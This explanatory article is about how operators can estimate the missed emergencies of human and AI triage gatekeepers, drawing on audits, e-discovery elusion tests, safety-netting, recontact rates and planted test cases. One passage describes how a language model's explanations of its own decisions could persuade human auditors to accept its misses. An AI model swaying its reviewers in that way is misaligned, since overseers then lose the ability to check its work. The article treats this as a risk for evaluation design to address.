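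Concentrating the audit near the threshold works poorly when the gatekeeper is confidently wrong. Suppose the gatekeeper does not recognise heart attacks that feel like indigestion, and 200 of the 250 misses have low scores. If the operator audits only cases near the threshold, it will estimate about 50 misses and a sensitivity of 94%, when the true sensitivity is 75%. If the operator audits both groups as in the table, the estimate is still right on average but less precise than one from a simple random audit of the same size, because most of the estimated total comes from three or four cases that each count 54 times. Confident mistakes are a realistic worry. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that the scores of many neural networks do not match the true probabilities, particularly in classifiers for rare categories.

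Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, uses weighted samples to estimate the share of its daily views that goes to content that breaks its rules (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*). The company weights each item by its views and its risk score. It adds a small constant to the score so that every item has some chance of selection, and gives unscored items a typical score so that new content isn't left out. Dobi and colleagues report that when the scores become less accurate, the confidence interval tends to widen but the estimate stays unbiased. If the estimated share jumps, experts recheck the violations that contribute most to it.

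The scores that guide the sampling can come from a model other than the gatekeeper. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, Zufall and Jia, 2023) showed in simulations that trained classifiers can make it much cheaper to estimate what share of rule-breaking posts a platform catches. In triage, a second model trained on different data might give high scores to some of the heart attacks that the gatekeeper classifies as harmless.

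### The elusion test in lawsuits

American lawyers have argued about audits of this kind for years. In a lawsuit, each side may have to search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones, and software usually decides which ones a lawyer reads. To check for omissions, lawyers draw a random sample from the "null set", the documents set aside as irrelevant. The share of the null set that is in fact relevant is called elusion, which is another name for the false omission rate.

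The customary sample is about 2,400 documents, because that gives a margin of error of two percentage points at 95% confidence. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" on the number 2,399. The margin applies to the elusion rate, but lawyers mostly want to know sensitivity, which they call recall. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) warns that the margin for recall is several times larger, so such a sample may identify a major failure but cannot guarantee success. For the hypothetical gatekeeper, if 10 of 2,400 sampled cases were misses, the estimated range for sensitivity would be 62% to 86%.

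In a patent dispute with O2COOL, Deal Genius redid some of its email searches and handed over 54 documents. It then sampled 2,397 of the 590,706 documents in the null set and found 2 relevant ones, a very low elusion rate of 0.08%. Philip Favro, a lawyer the court had appointed to settle disputes over the searches, reviewed the result in *Order Addressing the Parties' Dispute re Elusion Testing and Additional Search Terms* (July 2023). He calculated that this rate implied about 530 relevant documents in the null set, which had by then grown to 662,502. The searches may have missed many more relevant documents than the 54 they found.

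An extra search for two people's names turned up 28 relevant documents, none of them in the sample. Favro saw this as a reason to question the sample's reliability and ordered Deal Genius to review the results of one more search. The order was sensible, but the 28 documents are weak evidence against the sample. Each document had about a 1 in 250 chance of being sampled, so there was only about an 11% chance that the sample would include any of the 28. The sample gave a reasonable estimate of a small percentage, which still amounts to hundreds of documents out of 600,000.

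Targeted searches are useful for gatekeepers too. Searching all 60,000 closed requests for phrases such as "worst headache" doesn't measure the miss rate, but it can find a cluster of similar mistakes, of which a random sample of 2,000 would probably include one or none.

The other dispute concerns mistakes by people. In a common method, software passes the most promising documents to reviewers, who mark each one as relevant or not. An elusion test covers only documents that nobody reviewed, so it cannot detect relevant ones that a reviewer wrongly rejected. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* gives an invented example with five million documents:

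| What happened to the documents | Number | Actually relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers marked them relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| Reviewers marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody reviewed them | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

An elusion test alone gives a recall of 76% (250,000 / 330,000), while sampling all three groups gives 37% (225,000 / 605,000). These numbers come from an article by someone who has advised plaintiffs' lawyers, who generally benefit from stricter tests, and they were chosen to produce a large gap.

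In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave LLP published a study of about 45,000 documents from opioid litigation, in which 24 reviewers used ranking software. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that a sample of the documents the team left unreviewed contained nothing relevant, so the elusion test put the team's recall at 100%. An expert also read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection without knowing how the team had marked them. The team's recall was 64% when measured against the expert's judgments. A generative AI tool's recall was 88% by the same measure, though a larger share of the documents it selected were irrelevant.

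Courts have begun to require the broader sample. In a 2025 case about insulin prices, a defendant wanted its validation sample to exclude documents that had gone through quality control. According to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025), the judge ordered sampling from the full collection but declined to decide in advance when the review should stop.

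In triage, the counterpart of a wrongly rejected document is a request that the software escalates and a clinician then wrongly dismisses. If clinicians dismissed 75 of the 750 people in need whom the hypothetical gatekeeper escalates, only 67.5% of those in need would get help, and an audit of the cases that the software closed would miss those 75 people. Losses compound with more stages. Grossman and Cormack give the example of three stages that catch 70%, 80% and 75% of what reaches them, which leaves 42% overall. An audit of the whole service should therefore include every request that ended without help, whether the software or a clinician closed it.

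### Capture–recapture

Operators often learn of misses in several ways, none of them random. Biologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count the marked fish in the next catch.

Suppose hospital records reveal 60 of the gatekeeper's misses in a month and reports from GPs reveal 50, with 20 people on both lists. The GPs' reports therefore include 20 of the 60 people on the hospital list, or one third. If GPs report one third of all misses, and they reported 50, there must be 150 in total:

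total misses ≈ 60 × 50 ÷ 20 = 150

The two lists together contain 90 different people, so about 60 more are on neither. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain by roughly 40 either way.

The calculation assumes that being on one list makes a person no more or less likely to be on the other. This is doubtful, because a dramatic collapse both gets into hospital records and prompts a GP to complain. Suppose the gatekeeper misses 250 people. Of these, 150 become conspicuously ill, while the other 100 are ill for a week and recover or get a late diagnosis that nobody connects with the request. If hospital records reveal 40% of the 150 conspicuous cases and GPs independently report a third of the 150, the lists contain 60 and 50 people with 20 in common, as before. The estimate of 150 is then correct for the conspicuous cases but leaves out the other 100, so the gatekeeper's sensitivity appears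 to be 83% instead of 75%.

Lists that tend to include different people cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Few people would be on both a list of hospital patients and a list of deaths at home, and an overlap of 10 instead of 20 would double the estimate to 300. With three or more lists, statisticians can test whether some overlap more than expected by chance, but adding lists doesn't help count people whom none of the lists could include.

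A random audit avoids the dependence problem because chance determines which cases it includes. But if it finds 8 misses, only about 2 of them will also be among the 60 in the hospital records, and an estimate based on an overlap of 2 is too imprecise to be of much use. Capture–recapture is therefore most useful as a warning. If two lists barely overlap, many misses probably remain undiscovered, but a large overlap may only mean that both lists contain the same easy-to-find cases.

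### Escalating a few cases at random

Seeing a patient reveals more than reading a record, so an operator can escalate a small random share of cases whatever their score. If the hypothetical gatekeeper did this with 1% of the requests it would otherwise close, it would escalate 600 more people a month, an increase of 1.5%, including two or three it would have missed. After a year, the 7,200 random escalations would include about 30 such people, enough to estimate the sensitivity at between about 68% and 82% if the gatekeeper stayed the same.

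Random escalation also addresses the cause of selective labels, because it supplies outcomes for the kinds of cases that the gatekeeper classifies as safe. Developers can train the next version on those outcomes.

The main drawback is staff time. At 15 minutes each, 600 consultations take 150 hours a month. About 240 are needless for every one that reaches a person in need, compared with 52 among the gatekeeper's ordinary escalations, so random escalation is hard to justify as medical care alone. Some of the 600 patients would also worry or have tests unnecessarily, and other patients might wait longer. A service that is already turning away urgent cases should probably start by escalating a smaller share at random.

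One ethical objection is that a lottery gives some people better care than others with the same symptoms. But everyone the gatekeeper would have turned away has the same chance of being chosen, and those not chosen get what they would have got anyway, apart from any effect on waiting times. The reverse experiment, closing a random share of cases the gatekeeper wanted to escalate, is much harder to defend. It would show how many escalations are needless, but closing 1% of the 40,000 would leave seven or eight people a month without the prompt attention they needed.

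Operators also have a duty to act on what they find. If random escalation reveals that the gatekeeper overlooks a certain kind of heart attack, the operator should search the other closed cases for similar patients and contact them.

Clinicians should not know which cases were chosen at random. If the screen labels a request "random check", they have good reason to expect nothing serious and may examine the patient less carefully. The operator can mix these requests into the ordinary queue and hide the score of every request in it. *Unbiased Validation of Technology-Assisted Review for eDiscovery* (2024) proposes a similar solution for lawsuits, with reviewers making blind judgements as part of the normal review.

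### When the auditor is wrong

Often nobody can see the patient, and the auditor has only a transcript. Auditors then overlook some misses and call some correct decisions misses. When misses are rare, these false alarms distort the estimate more than the overlooked misses do. Dobi and colleagues point out that if 0.1% of items break a rule and the reviewer wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, about half of all flagged items are false alarms.

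Suppose an auditor recognises 80% of the hypothetical gatekeeper's misses and wrongly flags 0.5% of the correct decisions. The auditor will flag 0.83% of closed cases, which suggests nearly 500 misses a month and a sensitivity of 60%. Dobi and colleagues use a standard formula, the Rogan–Gladen correction, to remove this error:

true rate = (flagged share − f) ÷ (r − f)

Here f is the share of correct decisions that the auditor wrongly flags, and r is the share of misses that the auditor recognises. With f = 0.5% and r = 80%, the formula gives 0.42%, or 250 misses, which is correct. But if the operator mistakenly believes that f is 0.3%, the result is 400 misses, and at 0.7% it is about 100. Measuring f to within 0.2 percentage points takes nearly 5,000 cases known to have been closed correctly.

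Getting a second opinion only on flagged cases takes less work. An audit of 2,000 cases would flag about 17, which another clinician could review in an afternoon. This removes many false alarms but doesn't catch the misses that the first auditor overlooked.

Knowing the gatekeeper's decision can also sway auditors. Grossman and Cormack compare reviewers who know the earlier decision to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from people who knew the answer. They warn that no one can put a limit on the resulting error. If an audit includes only closed cases, auditors know that the gatekeeper considered every case safe. The operator should therefore mix in some escalated cases and hide the gatekeeper's decision and reasoning.

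The reasoning may be especially persuasive if a language model wrote it. In the Redgrave LLP study, the expert first marked 73 of the 1,000 sampled documents as relevant without seeing any AI output. The researchers then showed the expert the AI's explanations for 151 documents on which the expert and the AI disagreed, and the expert changed 10 of them to relevant. As Cameron observes, no second expert judged whether the AI had corrected the first expert or merely persuaded them, and the researchers never tested whether its explanations could lead the expert to change a "relevant" verdict to "not relevant". An AI gatekeeper's explanation of why it closed a case would push an auditor in that untested direction, toward agreeing that the case didn't need escalation.

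Even careful independent readers disagree. According to Grossman and Cormack, an expert who assessed a whole collection of documents would achieve only about 65% recall when measured against a second expert's judgements. A majority vote of three experts might raise this to 75%.

Language models could read all 60,000 closed cases, which would remove the sampling uncertainty. At Pinterest, language models made labelling about 15 times faster and more than 10 times cheaper than human review. But there would still be false alarms, about 300 a month at a rate of 0.5%. A model similar to the gatekeeper might also miss the same patients.

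No reader, human or machine, can detect a danger that left no trace in the transcript. If the operator measures r by having a second person read the same transcripts, both readers will miss such cases, and the estimate of r will be too high. Randomly escalated patients provide a better test, because a clinician has spoken to them or examined them. Auditors can read those patients' original requests without knowing what the clinician found. A year of random escalation at 1% would supply about 7,170 correct decisions, enough to measure f well, but only about 30 misses. With so few misses, an estimated r of 80% would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points either way.

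## Safety-netting as protection and as a source of evidence

The record an auditor reads stops when the contact ends, but the patient sees how the illness develops afterwards. Safety-netting means telling patients who are not escalated by the gatekeeper what to watch for, by when, and how to come back. A recontact occurs when one of these patients later returns to the same service or turns to another.

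Roger Neighbour, an English GP, introduced the term "safety-netting" in a 1987 book on consultations. Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues (2022), in *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up*, list the three questions Neighbour wanted doctors to ask themselves: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. The term now also covers the advice the patient takes home. A doctor giving good advice admits that the assessment may be wrong, names specific warning signs, sets a time limit for seeking further help and explains how to get it.

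Suppose a nurse thinks the man with stomach pain has a stomach bug. Poor advice would be: "It's just a bug. Take paracetamol and ring back if it gets worse." Better advice would be: "This is most likely a bug, but I can't rule out appendicitis over the phone. A bug should start to ease by tomorrow evening. If it hasn't, ring us again, even if the pain is no worse. Ring at once if the pain moves to the lower right of your belly, if it hurts to walk, or if you can't keep water down. You won't be wasting anyone's time."

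The poor version leaves the man to decide what "worse" means, and it doesn't cover pain that stays the same for three days. The last sentence of the better version matters too, because patients need an explicit invitation to come back. Friedemann Smith and colleagues found that patients fear looking like time-wasters if they return with the same symptoms.

Telling a patient to call for help if a warning sign appears is also useless if the patient already has that sign. *NHS 111's response to callers with Covid-19-related symptoms during the pandemic*, by England's Healthcare Safety Investigation Branch (HSIB), describes Dr C, a 45-year-old man with diabetes. In March 2020 he told a clinician that he could not sleep because he "couldn't breathe properly". The clinician prescribed an inhaler and antibiotics, and told him to call 999 if he had any breathing problems. His partner called 999 the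 next day, and Dr C later died in hospital.

### Two functions

Safety-netting limits the harm of a miss by shortening the delay before treatment. It can also turn a silent omission into an event that the service can count, but it does not always do both. If the man with stomach pain goes straight to an emergency department, the advice has protected him, but the service that missed him has no record of the miss unless the two sets of records are linked. If he instead fills in the same online form again and gets the same answer, the service has a record of his return, but he is no safer.

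Where patients go when they seek help again therefore affects how much the service learns. Edwards, Caddick and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations*, analysed recordings of 96 GP phone consultations in south-west England and found 93 pieces of safety-net advice. Of these, 72 told the patient to come back to the practice, where staff could easily link the second contact to the first. Only 7 mentioned the emergency services and 2 mentioned NHS 111.

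### What callers understand and remember

The GPs gave safety-net advice in 58 of the 96 consultations. In about two thirds of the 93 pieces of advice, they did not say when to act, and only four consultations included anything in writing. Dutch triage staff did worse, giving test callers about 40% of the home-care and safety-net advice that researchers expected.

Patients often misremember whether they received safety-net advice. Of 55 patients who had received it and answered a questionnaire, 38 remembered it. Of 35 who had received none, 13 reported that they had. A survey would have estimated that 57% of patients received advice, close to the true 61%, but only because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out. Medical notes are also unreliable, since they mentioned the advice in only 34 of the 53 consultations where it was given and notes were available.

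*Understanding of and adherence to advice after telephone counselling by nurse* (Hansen and Hunskaar, 2011) compared 100 callers' accounts with recordings of their calls to a Norwegian out-of-hours clinic. All but one caller said they had understood the nurse. Callers' answers about whether the nurse had explained what to look for matched the recordings in 73 cases, but chance would have produced about 56 matches. Callers reported an invitation to call back if necessary in 79 cases, but a listener heard one clearly in only 63.

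These studies probably give too favourable a picture. Edwards and colleagues excluded patients who could not consult in English, and only GPs who agreed to take part contributed recordings. In Norway, callers who did not speak fluent Norwegian trusted the nurses less and more often felt that their questions had gone unanswered, though there were only 16 such callers.

One inexpensive remedy is to ask callers to repeat the advice in their own words, as Hansen and Hunskaar suggest. *Safety-netting strategies for primary and emergency care*, which patients and clinicians in Sweden helped to design, includes a similar question.

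### Whether callers follow the advice

Nakubulwa, Greenfield and colleagues (2022), in *To what extent do callers follow the advice given*, linked London NHS 111 calls to later use of urgent care. Callers followed 83% of self-care advice but only 42% of advice to go to an emergency department. Tran, Gibson and colleagues (2017), in *Compliance with telephone triage advice among adults aged 45 years and older*, found that callers to an Australian helpline followed 78% of self-care advice and 69% of advice to go to an emergency department. *Concordance between 8-1-1 HealthLink BC Emergency iDoctor-in-assistance (HEiDi) virtual physician advice* summarises research in Calgary, where callers also mostly followed advice to monitor symptoms at home, but only 52% of those told to go to an emergency department immediately did so.

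If people are most likely to follow advice when told to stay at home, a wrong decision not to escalate is especially likely to go uncorrected. But part of this pattern comes from how following advice is defined. In the London study, callers counted as following self-care advice if the data showed no further contact about the same complaint. A caller who died at home without seeking help would therefore count as following the advice, while one who rang back because the pain got worse, as the nurse had instructed, would count as ignoring it. The data were also missing the advice given in two thirds of the episodes.

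Hansen and Hunskaar asked 100 callers, an average of nine days after the call, whether they had followed the nurse's advice, and 93 said they had. These included all 74 who trusted the nurse and 19 of the 26 who had doubts. Ten callers had got worse. Five of them contacted their GP and four contacted the clinic again. Some may have done both, so between one and five contacted neither. In total, eleven callers contacted the clinic again, and seven of them had not got worse.

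These numbers are very small, and the study may have missed some of the most important cases. The researchers could not reach 19 people by phone, and another could not take part because they were in hospital.

### Whether safety-netting changes outcomes

Doctors widely regard safety-netting as good practice, but there is little direct evidence that it prevents harm. Of the 64 research articles that Friedemann Smith and colleagues reviewed, two were randomised trials. Most of the others were qualitative studies, which can show why a patient hesitates to return but not how many lives a better explanation would save. The reviewers also found too little evidence to make specific recommendations for remote consultations.

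The best comparative evidence concerns children. *Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 30 studies, mostly randomised trials. Giving parents advice on paper reduced the odds of a return visit by about a quarter. If 20 in 100 children would normally return, about 16 would return with a leaflet. Leaflets may also reduce antibiotic prescribing, but the evidence for this is of very low certainty.

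Fewer return visits are a good result only if none of the four children who stayed away had a serious illness such as meningitis. The review doesn't show whether this was so, because missed serious illness was not among its outcomes. Videos, websites and spoken advice may have improved parents' knowledge, but leaflets did not clearly do so, which means a leaflet might reassure parents without making them better at recognising serious illness.

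A trial that measured harm would have to be large. If 50 of the 60,000 people whose requests the hypothetical gatekeeper closes each month came to serious harm, and better advice would halve that number, a trial would need about 57,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No ordinary GP practice could run it, but a national AI gatekeeper could randomly assign two versions of its advice and recruit enough people in about two months. Everyone would get at least the usual advice. The operator would still need linked hospital and death records to find the most important patients, those who never came back.

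### Recontact rates as a safety measure

Recontacts are attractive as a routine measure because the operator already has most of the data and can see a change within days. Ambulance services have used them for years. Guidance from NHS England (2013) included "Re-Contact Rate Following Discharge of Care" among its indicators for ambulance services.

NHS 111 has no equivalent national measure. NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care Aggregate Data Collection Specification 2026-27* (2026) requires services to count calls, waiting times, call-backs by clinicians and dispositions, but not repeat callers. The 11 items added in April 2026 all cover what happens when a clinician reviews a call that first received an ambulance or emergency-centre disposition, so they will show how often clinicians downgrade urgent decisions. The specification has no corresponding count of people who received self-care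 advice and needed something more urgent when they rang again.

A raw recontact rate would be hard to interpret, though. Suppose 60% of the people the hypothetical gatekeeper misses contact it again within a week, as do 5% of the other people it does not escalate. The second figure is plausible because about 4% of calls to Copenhagen's 1813 hotline are repeat calls within two days. The table shows what happens if the number of misses doubles, and if everyone also becomes a fifth less likely to return because they have lost faith in the service.

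| | People missed | Missed people who return | Others who return | Recontact rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 250 | 150 | 2,988 | 5.2% |
| Misses double | 500 | 300 | 2,975 | 5.5% |
| Misses double and trust falls | 500 | 240 | 2,380 | 4.4% |

In the last row, the gatekeeper has become twice as dangerous while its recontact rate has improved.

Recontacts have mixed causes. *An analysis of ambulance re-contacts after non-conveyance* examined 13,879 Dutch ambulance call-outs after which the crew did not take the patient to hospital. Another ambulance contact followed within 72 hours in 585 cases (4.2%). The researchers could classify 547 of these, and attributed 49% to the illness, 24% to the patient, 19% to professionals and 8% to unrelated problems. Very few involved mistakes by ambulance staff in diagnosis or treatment. Since few of the recontacting patients died, the researchers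 concluded that decisions not to take people to hospital were safe. This evidence is reassuring about patients who called again, but it doesn't cover anyone who deteriorated without calling.

Return rates can also mislead when managers compare staff. *Nurse telephone triage in out-of-hours GP practice* (Moll van Charante, ter Riet and colleagues, 2006) followed 1,421 initial contacts at a Dutch GP cooperative. After advice from a nurse alone, 34% of patients consulted a GP about the same problem within two weeks, compared with 27% after contact with an out-of-hours GP. The nurses look less safe on that measure, but at the first return visit GPs sent only 1.5% of all the nurses' patients to hospital, compared with 3.8% of the out-of-hours GPs' patients. The nurses had probably kept the milder cases, and some of their patients may have postponed a routine visit to the GP.

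A better measure would be the number of recontacts that end in escalation or admission, per 1,000 people not escalated the first time. This removes most of the worried people who turn out to be well. It still depends on who returns, and the HSIB investigation found several reasons why seriously ill people may not:

- Some are too ill. Ali, a 66-year-old man with diabetes, rang NHS 111 repeatedly in April 2020. By his last call he could barely answer questions, and his wife had to speak for him. A patient living alone would have had nobody to take over.
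- Some feel discouraged. NHS 111's script for callers with self-care advice stated that "the NHS needs the problem to be managed at home". Families told the investigators that such messages had made people reluctant to ring again.
- Some cannot get through or make themselves understood. NHS 111 answered only about half of its calls in March 2020, and some families mentioned language difficulties.

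HSIB chose four cases to illustrate concerns that families had raised, so the investigation cannot show how common these barriers were. All four date from the early pandemic, when the pressure to stay at home was unusually strong.

### Calling people back

A scheduled call-back does not depend on the patient's willingness to return. If the operator's staff called a random 1% of the people the hypothetical gatekeeper did not escalate, they would make 600 calls a month, which would take 50 hours at five minutes each. They could ask what has happened since the first contact, which an audit of the original transcript cannot show.

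The sample would contain only two or three missed people a month, so it is no more precise than a random audit of the same size. If staff also failed to reach 14% of the sample, the proportion of callers who did not answer Hansen and Hunskaar, staff would know nothing about 85 of the 600 people. If they confirmed two misses among the other 515, the total could be anywhere from 2 to 87. Staff should therefore check hospital and death records for everyone they cannot reach.

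Call-backs are particularly useful for measuring how well passive safety-netting works. Over a year, 7,200 random calls would reach about 30 missed people if everyone answered. If 18 of those 30 had already returned to the service for help, the operator could estimate that 60% of missed people return on their own. Since 150 missed people return each month, the operator could then estimate 250 misses a month in all, although with only 30 cases to go on, the plausible range would be about 190 to 350.

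The best time to call depends on the purpose. Calling the next morning gives a missed patient the best chance of prompt treatment, but it is too early to learn whether that patient would have returned unprompted. Waiting a week makes it possible to find out, but leaves the patient at risk in the meantime. An operator could call people with worrying symptoms early to protect them and keep a separate random sample for measurement, while giving both groups safety-net advice and immediately helping anyone who turns out to need it.

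Someone must also be responsible for acting on the answers. *Governing the attention dividend*, an article about how health services should use the clinician time that AI saves, recommends assigning follow-up to a named clinician or team member. It argues that organised follow-up separates real reassurance from false reassurance.

### When someone returns to an AI gatekeeper

A person who follows the safety-net advice may return to the same program. A rule-based tool will repeat its mistake if it receives the same answers. A language model may phrase its reply differently and still fail to recognise the illness. New symptoms may change the result, but a patient whose pain has persisted has little new to enter.

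Human services have the same weakness to a lesser degree, so sending a returning patient to a human helps only if the human treats the return itself as a warning. *The Shared Safety Net Action Plan (SSNAP)* cites a study of 3,298 British patients whose cancer was diagnosed as an emergency. In the preceding weeks and months, 41% of them had consulted a GP at least three times. In Ali's case, after the third of the calls made between 6 and 9 April, the software recommended an ambulance, subject to a clinician's approval. The clinician advised him to stay at home instead, and he died later that day.

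English services have tried several rules for repeat callers. Pulse's *NHS 111 redirecting 'frequent fliers' back to GPs* describes the original rule, under which anyone who called three times in four days was to be assessed for an ambulance or, failing that, be able to speak to a GP within an hour. The British Medical Association's GPs' committee called the way the service applied this rule a "charter for queue jumpers".

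NHS Digital's *What is the Repeat Caller Service?* describes a national system that searches for earlier calls at the start of each NHS 111 contact. If it finds two within the previous 96 hours, the adviser must at least transfer the caller to a clinician. The check also applies to people whom 111 Online refers to the telephone service. It may not catch someone who gets self-care advice from the website three times without being referred. The system deletes its records after 96 hours, so it would also miss a patient who returns after five days.

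Primary Care 24's *Repeat Out-of-Hours Calls About the Same Patient in a Short Time Period* (2020) sets a stricter rule for one out-of-hours provider, following a 2007 inquiry into the case of Penny Campbell. After a second call about a patient in the same or the next out-of-hours period, clinicians should normally offer to see the patient face to face, and must record why if they do not. The provider also informs the patient's GP on the next working day.

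For an automated gatekeeper, waiting for a third contact seems hard to justify. Suppose the hypothetical gatekeeper's operator sends people to a clinician whenever they return within a week. Using the figures in the first row of the table, this adds 3,138 escalations a month, an increase of 8%, and reaches 150 missed people. That is about 20 needless escalations for each missed person reached, compared with 52 for each correct escalation on first contact. Even if people hoping to jump the queue doubled the number of other returners, the ratio would be about 40. Without that doubling, the rule would be less efficient than the gatekeeper's ordinary escalations only if fewer than about 57 of the 250 missed people came back.

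The rule has to cover the app, the website and the phone line together, or a patient who switches between them will look like a new patient. The clinician should see both requests and question the patient afresh before reading the program's earlier conclusion. The operator should record what the clinician decides, because each repeat request that the clinician rates as more urgent than the program did is a likely miss that the gatekeeper's developers can study.

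Edwards and colleagues suggest that AI tools could write out safety-net advice for patients and alert GPs who forget to give any. An automated gatekeeper could also send every patient a written time limit and a direct link to a human. But chatbots often give conditional advice where a decision is needed. Telling someone with severe pain to seek help "if the pain becomes severe" repeats the mistake made with Dr C. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have followed patients to see whether safety-net advice from a language model brings the right people back in time.

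## Testing with cases whose right answer is known

Linked records, audits and call-backs all start with real patients, so evaluators have to find out afterwards who needed help. A planted case is a test case whose right answer evaluators know in advance. They give it to the gatekeeper as a written vignette or through an actor. If an actor describes an illness that needs attention that night and gets self-care advice, evaluators know, without searching hospital records, that the gatekeeper has missed the case.

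Planted cases make misses much easier to find. An audit of 600 closed requests at the hypothetical gatekeeper would find two or three misses on average. If the operator submitted 100 planted cases that all needed prompt attention and resembled real ones, the gatekeeper would miss about 25, and the operator could estimate its sensitivity to within about nine percentage points. Evaluators can also change one detail of a planted case and submit it again, which they cannot do with a real patient.

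### Undercover calls to 17 Dutch centres

Derkx, Rethans and colleagues (2008), in *Quality of clinical aspects of call handling*, trained lay people to ring 17 Dutch out-of-hours centres while posing as patients or parents. Over 12 months, the callers presented seven cases three times to each centre, for a total of 357 calls. Of the country's 105 centres, 98 had agreed to take part if selected, but the researchers did not tell the 17 they had been chosen. The callers rang from home between 7 and 9 in the evening, recorded the calls and answered questions from a script. Panels of GPs had agreed on the right outcome for each case and the questions staff needed to ask.

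Six of the cases formed three pairs. The two cases in each pair differed in a single answer, which the caller gave only if asked. In one pair, a parent says that a five-year-old boy has just vomited and asks whether to give him paracetamol. The boy also has a slight headache in both cases. In the harmless case, he has not hurt his head. In the other, he fell while playing that afternoon and has a swelling on the back of his head, so a doctor should see him the same evening.

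| Complaint | Answer that made the case urgent | Right advice, harmless version | Right advice, urgent version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult with a nosebleed | Several new bruises | 96% | 2% |
| Adult with a fever | Irregular use of antimalarial drugs | 94% | 22% |
| Child who is vomiting | A head injury a few hours ago | 96% | 2% |

Staff gave the right advice every time in the seventh case, a feverish child who needed only self-care. Across all 357 calls, they gave the right advice in 58%, underestimated the urgency in 41% and overestimated it in 1%.

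The 41% makes the centres look better than they were, because it includes calls that nobody could undertriage. Only 153 calls concerned someone who needed to be seen that evening, and staff told 17 of those callers to come in (the results for each case imply 13), a sensitivity of at most 11%. Telling every caller to stay at home would have been right in 204 of the 357 calls (57%), almost exactly the share that staff got right.

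When Derkx and colleagues wrote to the centres afterwards, none reported detecting an undercover caller. Someone may have suspected a call and forgotten by the time the letter came, but the staff probably behaved as they did on any other evening. But the cases were not typical of an evening's calls. The researchers left out anything that needed immediate care or a home visit, and some of the GPs thought a nosebleed with bruises was quite uncommon. The study also predates the software that Dutch centres use now, so it is poor evidence about their current performance.

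### How a pair exposes a lucky answer

A nurse who never asks about head injuries will hear the same thing in both calls about the vomiting boy. She has no basis for treating them differently, so she can expect to get only one right. We can't judge her questioning from her success with the harmless version unless we also know how she handled the other.

Subtracting the escalation rate for harmless calls from the rate for urgent calls roughly estimates how often the decisive answer changed the decision. The right advice in a harmless case was self-care, the lowest level of urgency, so wrong advice generally meant that staff escalated the call. For the adult with a fever, staff escalated 22% of the urgent calls and about 6% of the harmless ones, a difference of 16 percentage points. For the nosebleed and the vomiting child, the corresponding rates were 2% and about 4%, so the bruises and the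 head injury had no detectable influence on the advice callers received.

The recordings show why. On average, staff asked 21% of the required questions, and only 54% of the questions they asked were on the GPs' list. They often asked callers with a nosebleed about allergies or high blood pressure but not about bruises or the amount of blood lost. An experienced nurse can reasonably skip some questions after hearing something alarming, but most of these calls ended in self-care advice, which requires ruling out the dangers first. Some of the correct escalations were also lucky, since the researchers could identify no clinical reason for 7 of the 17.

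Asking more questions didn't guarantee better decisions. One centre asked 42% of the required questions, twice the average, but gave the right advice in only 52% of its calls. At another, a staff member heard about the bruises on a Friday evening, said something might be wrong with the caller's blood, and suggested seeing a doctor the following week. GPs rang back six of the callers who had taken antimalarial drugs and told four to look after themselves at home.

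A rule-based program would at least ask its programmed questions every time, but a language model chooses its own, as the Dutch staff did. Evaluators can use the same kind of pair to test whether it asks the right ones.

### ChatGPT Health and four emergency vignettes

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer health tool, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, tested it on 30 clinical scenarios. They wrote two versions of each scenario, one with only symptoms and medical history and one that added findings such as blood tests and pulse. Each of the resulting 60 vignettes had 16 variants, which varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends played down the symptoms, and whether the patient faced a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance. This produced 960 responses.

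The tool had to choose one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the right answers using clinical guidelines. For half the vignettes, they accepted either of two neighbouring letters.

The result that attracted most attention was that the tool undertriaged 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from four vignettes covering two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The researchers later tested four textbook emergencies as well. Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables give the number of misses for each:

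| Illness | Missed, symptoms only | Missed, with test results |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a torn aorta | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

The first two rows contain 33 misses in 64 responses, or 52%. Including the textbook emergencies would lower the rate to 33 in 192, or 17%. Both figures depend on which illnesses the researchers chose, so neither is the tool's true miss rate.

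The number of responses also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. In the published peer reviews of the ChatGPT Health paper, one referee objected that the variants barely affected the answers, so the researchers had not really tested the tool 960 times. Sixteen almost identical descriptions of one asthma attack are closer to one test case than to sixteen. Similarly, the 128 correct answers on textbook emergencies cover only four illnesses, so they don't justify the miss rate below about 2% that the rule of three would give for 128 independent cases.

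Ramaswamy and colleagues reply that the failures they found were serious whatever the exact rate. In the version with test results, the asthma patient had used a rescue inhaler four times and had slightly raised carbon dioxide in the blood, a sign of failing breathing. The tool's explanation included this sign, but also said that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The researchers suggest that it handles classic emergencies well but fails when the danger depends on how the illness is likely to progress.

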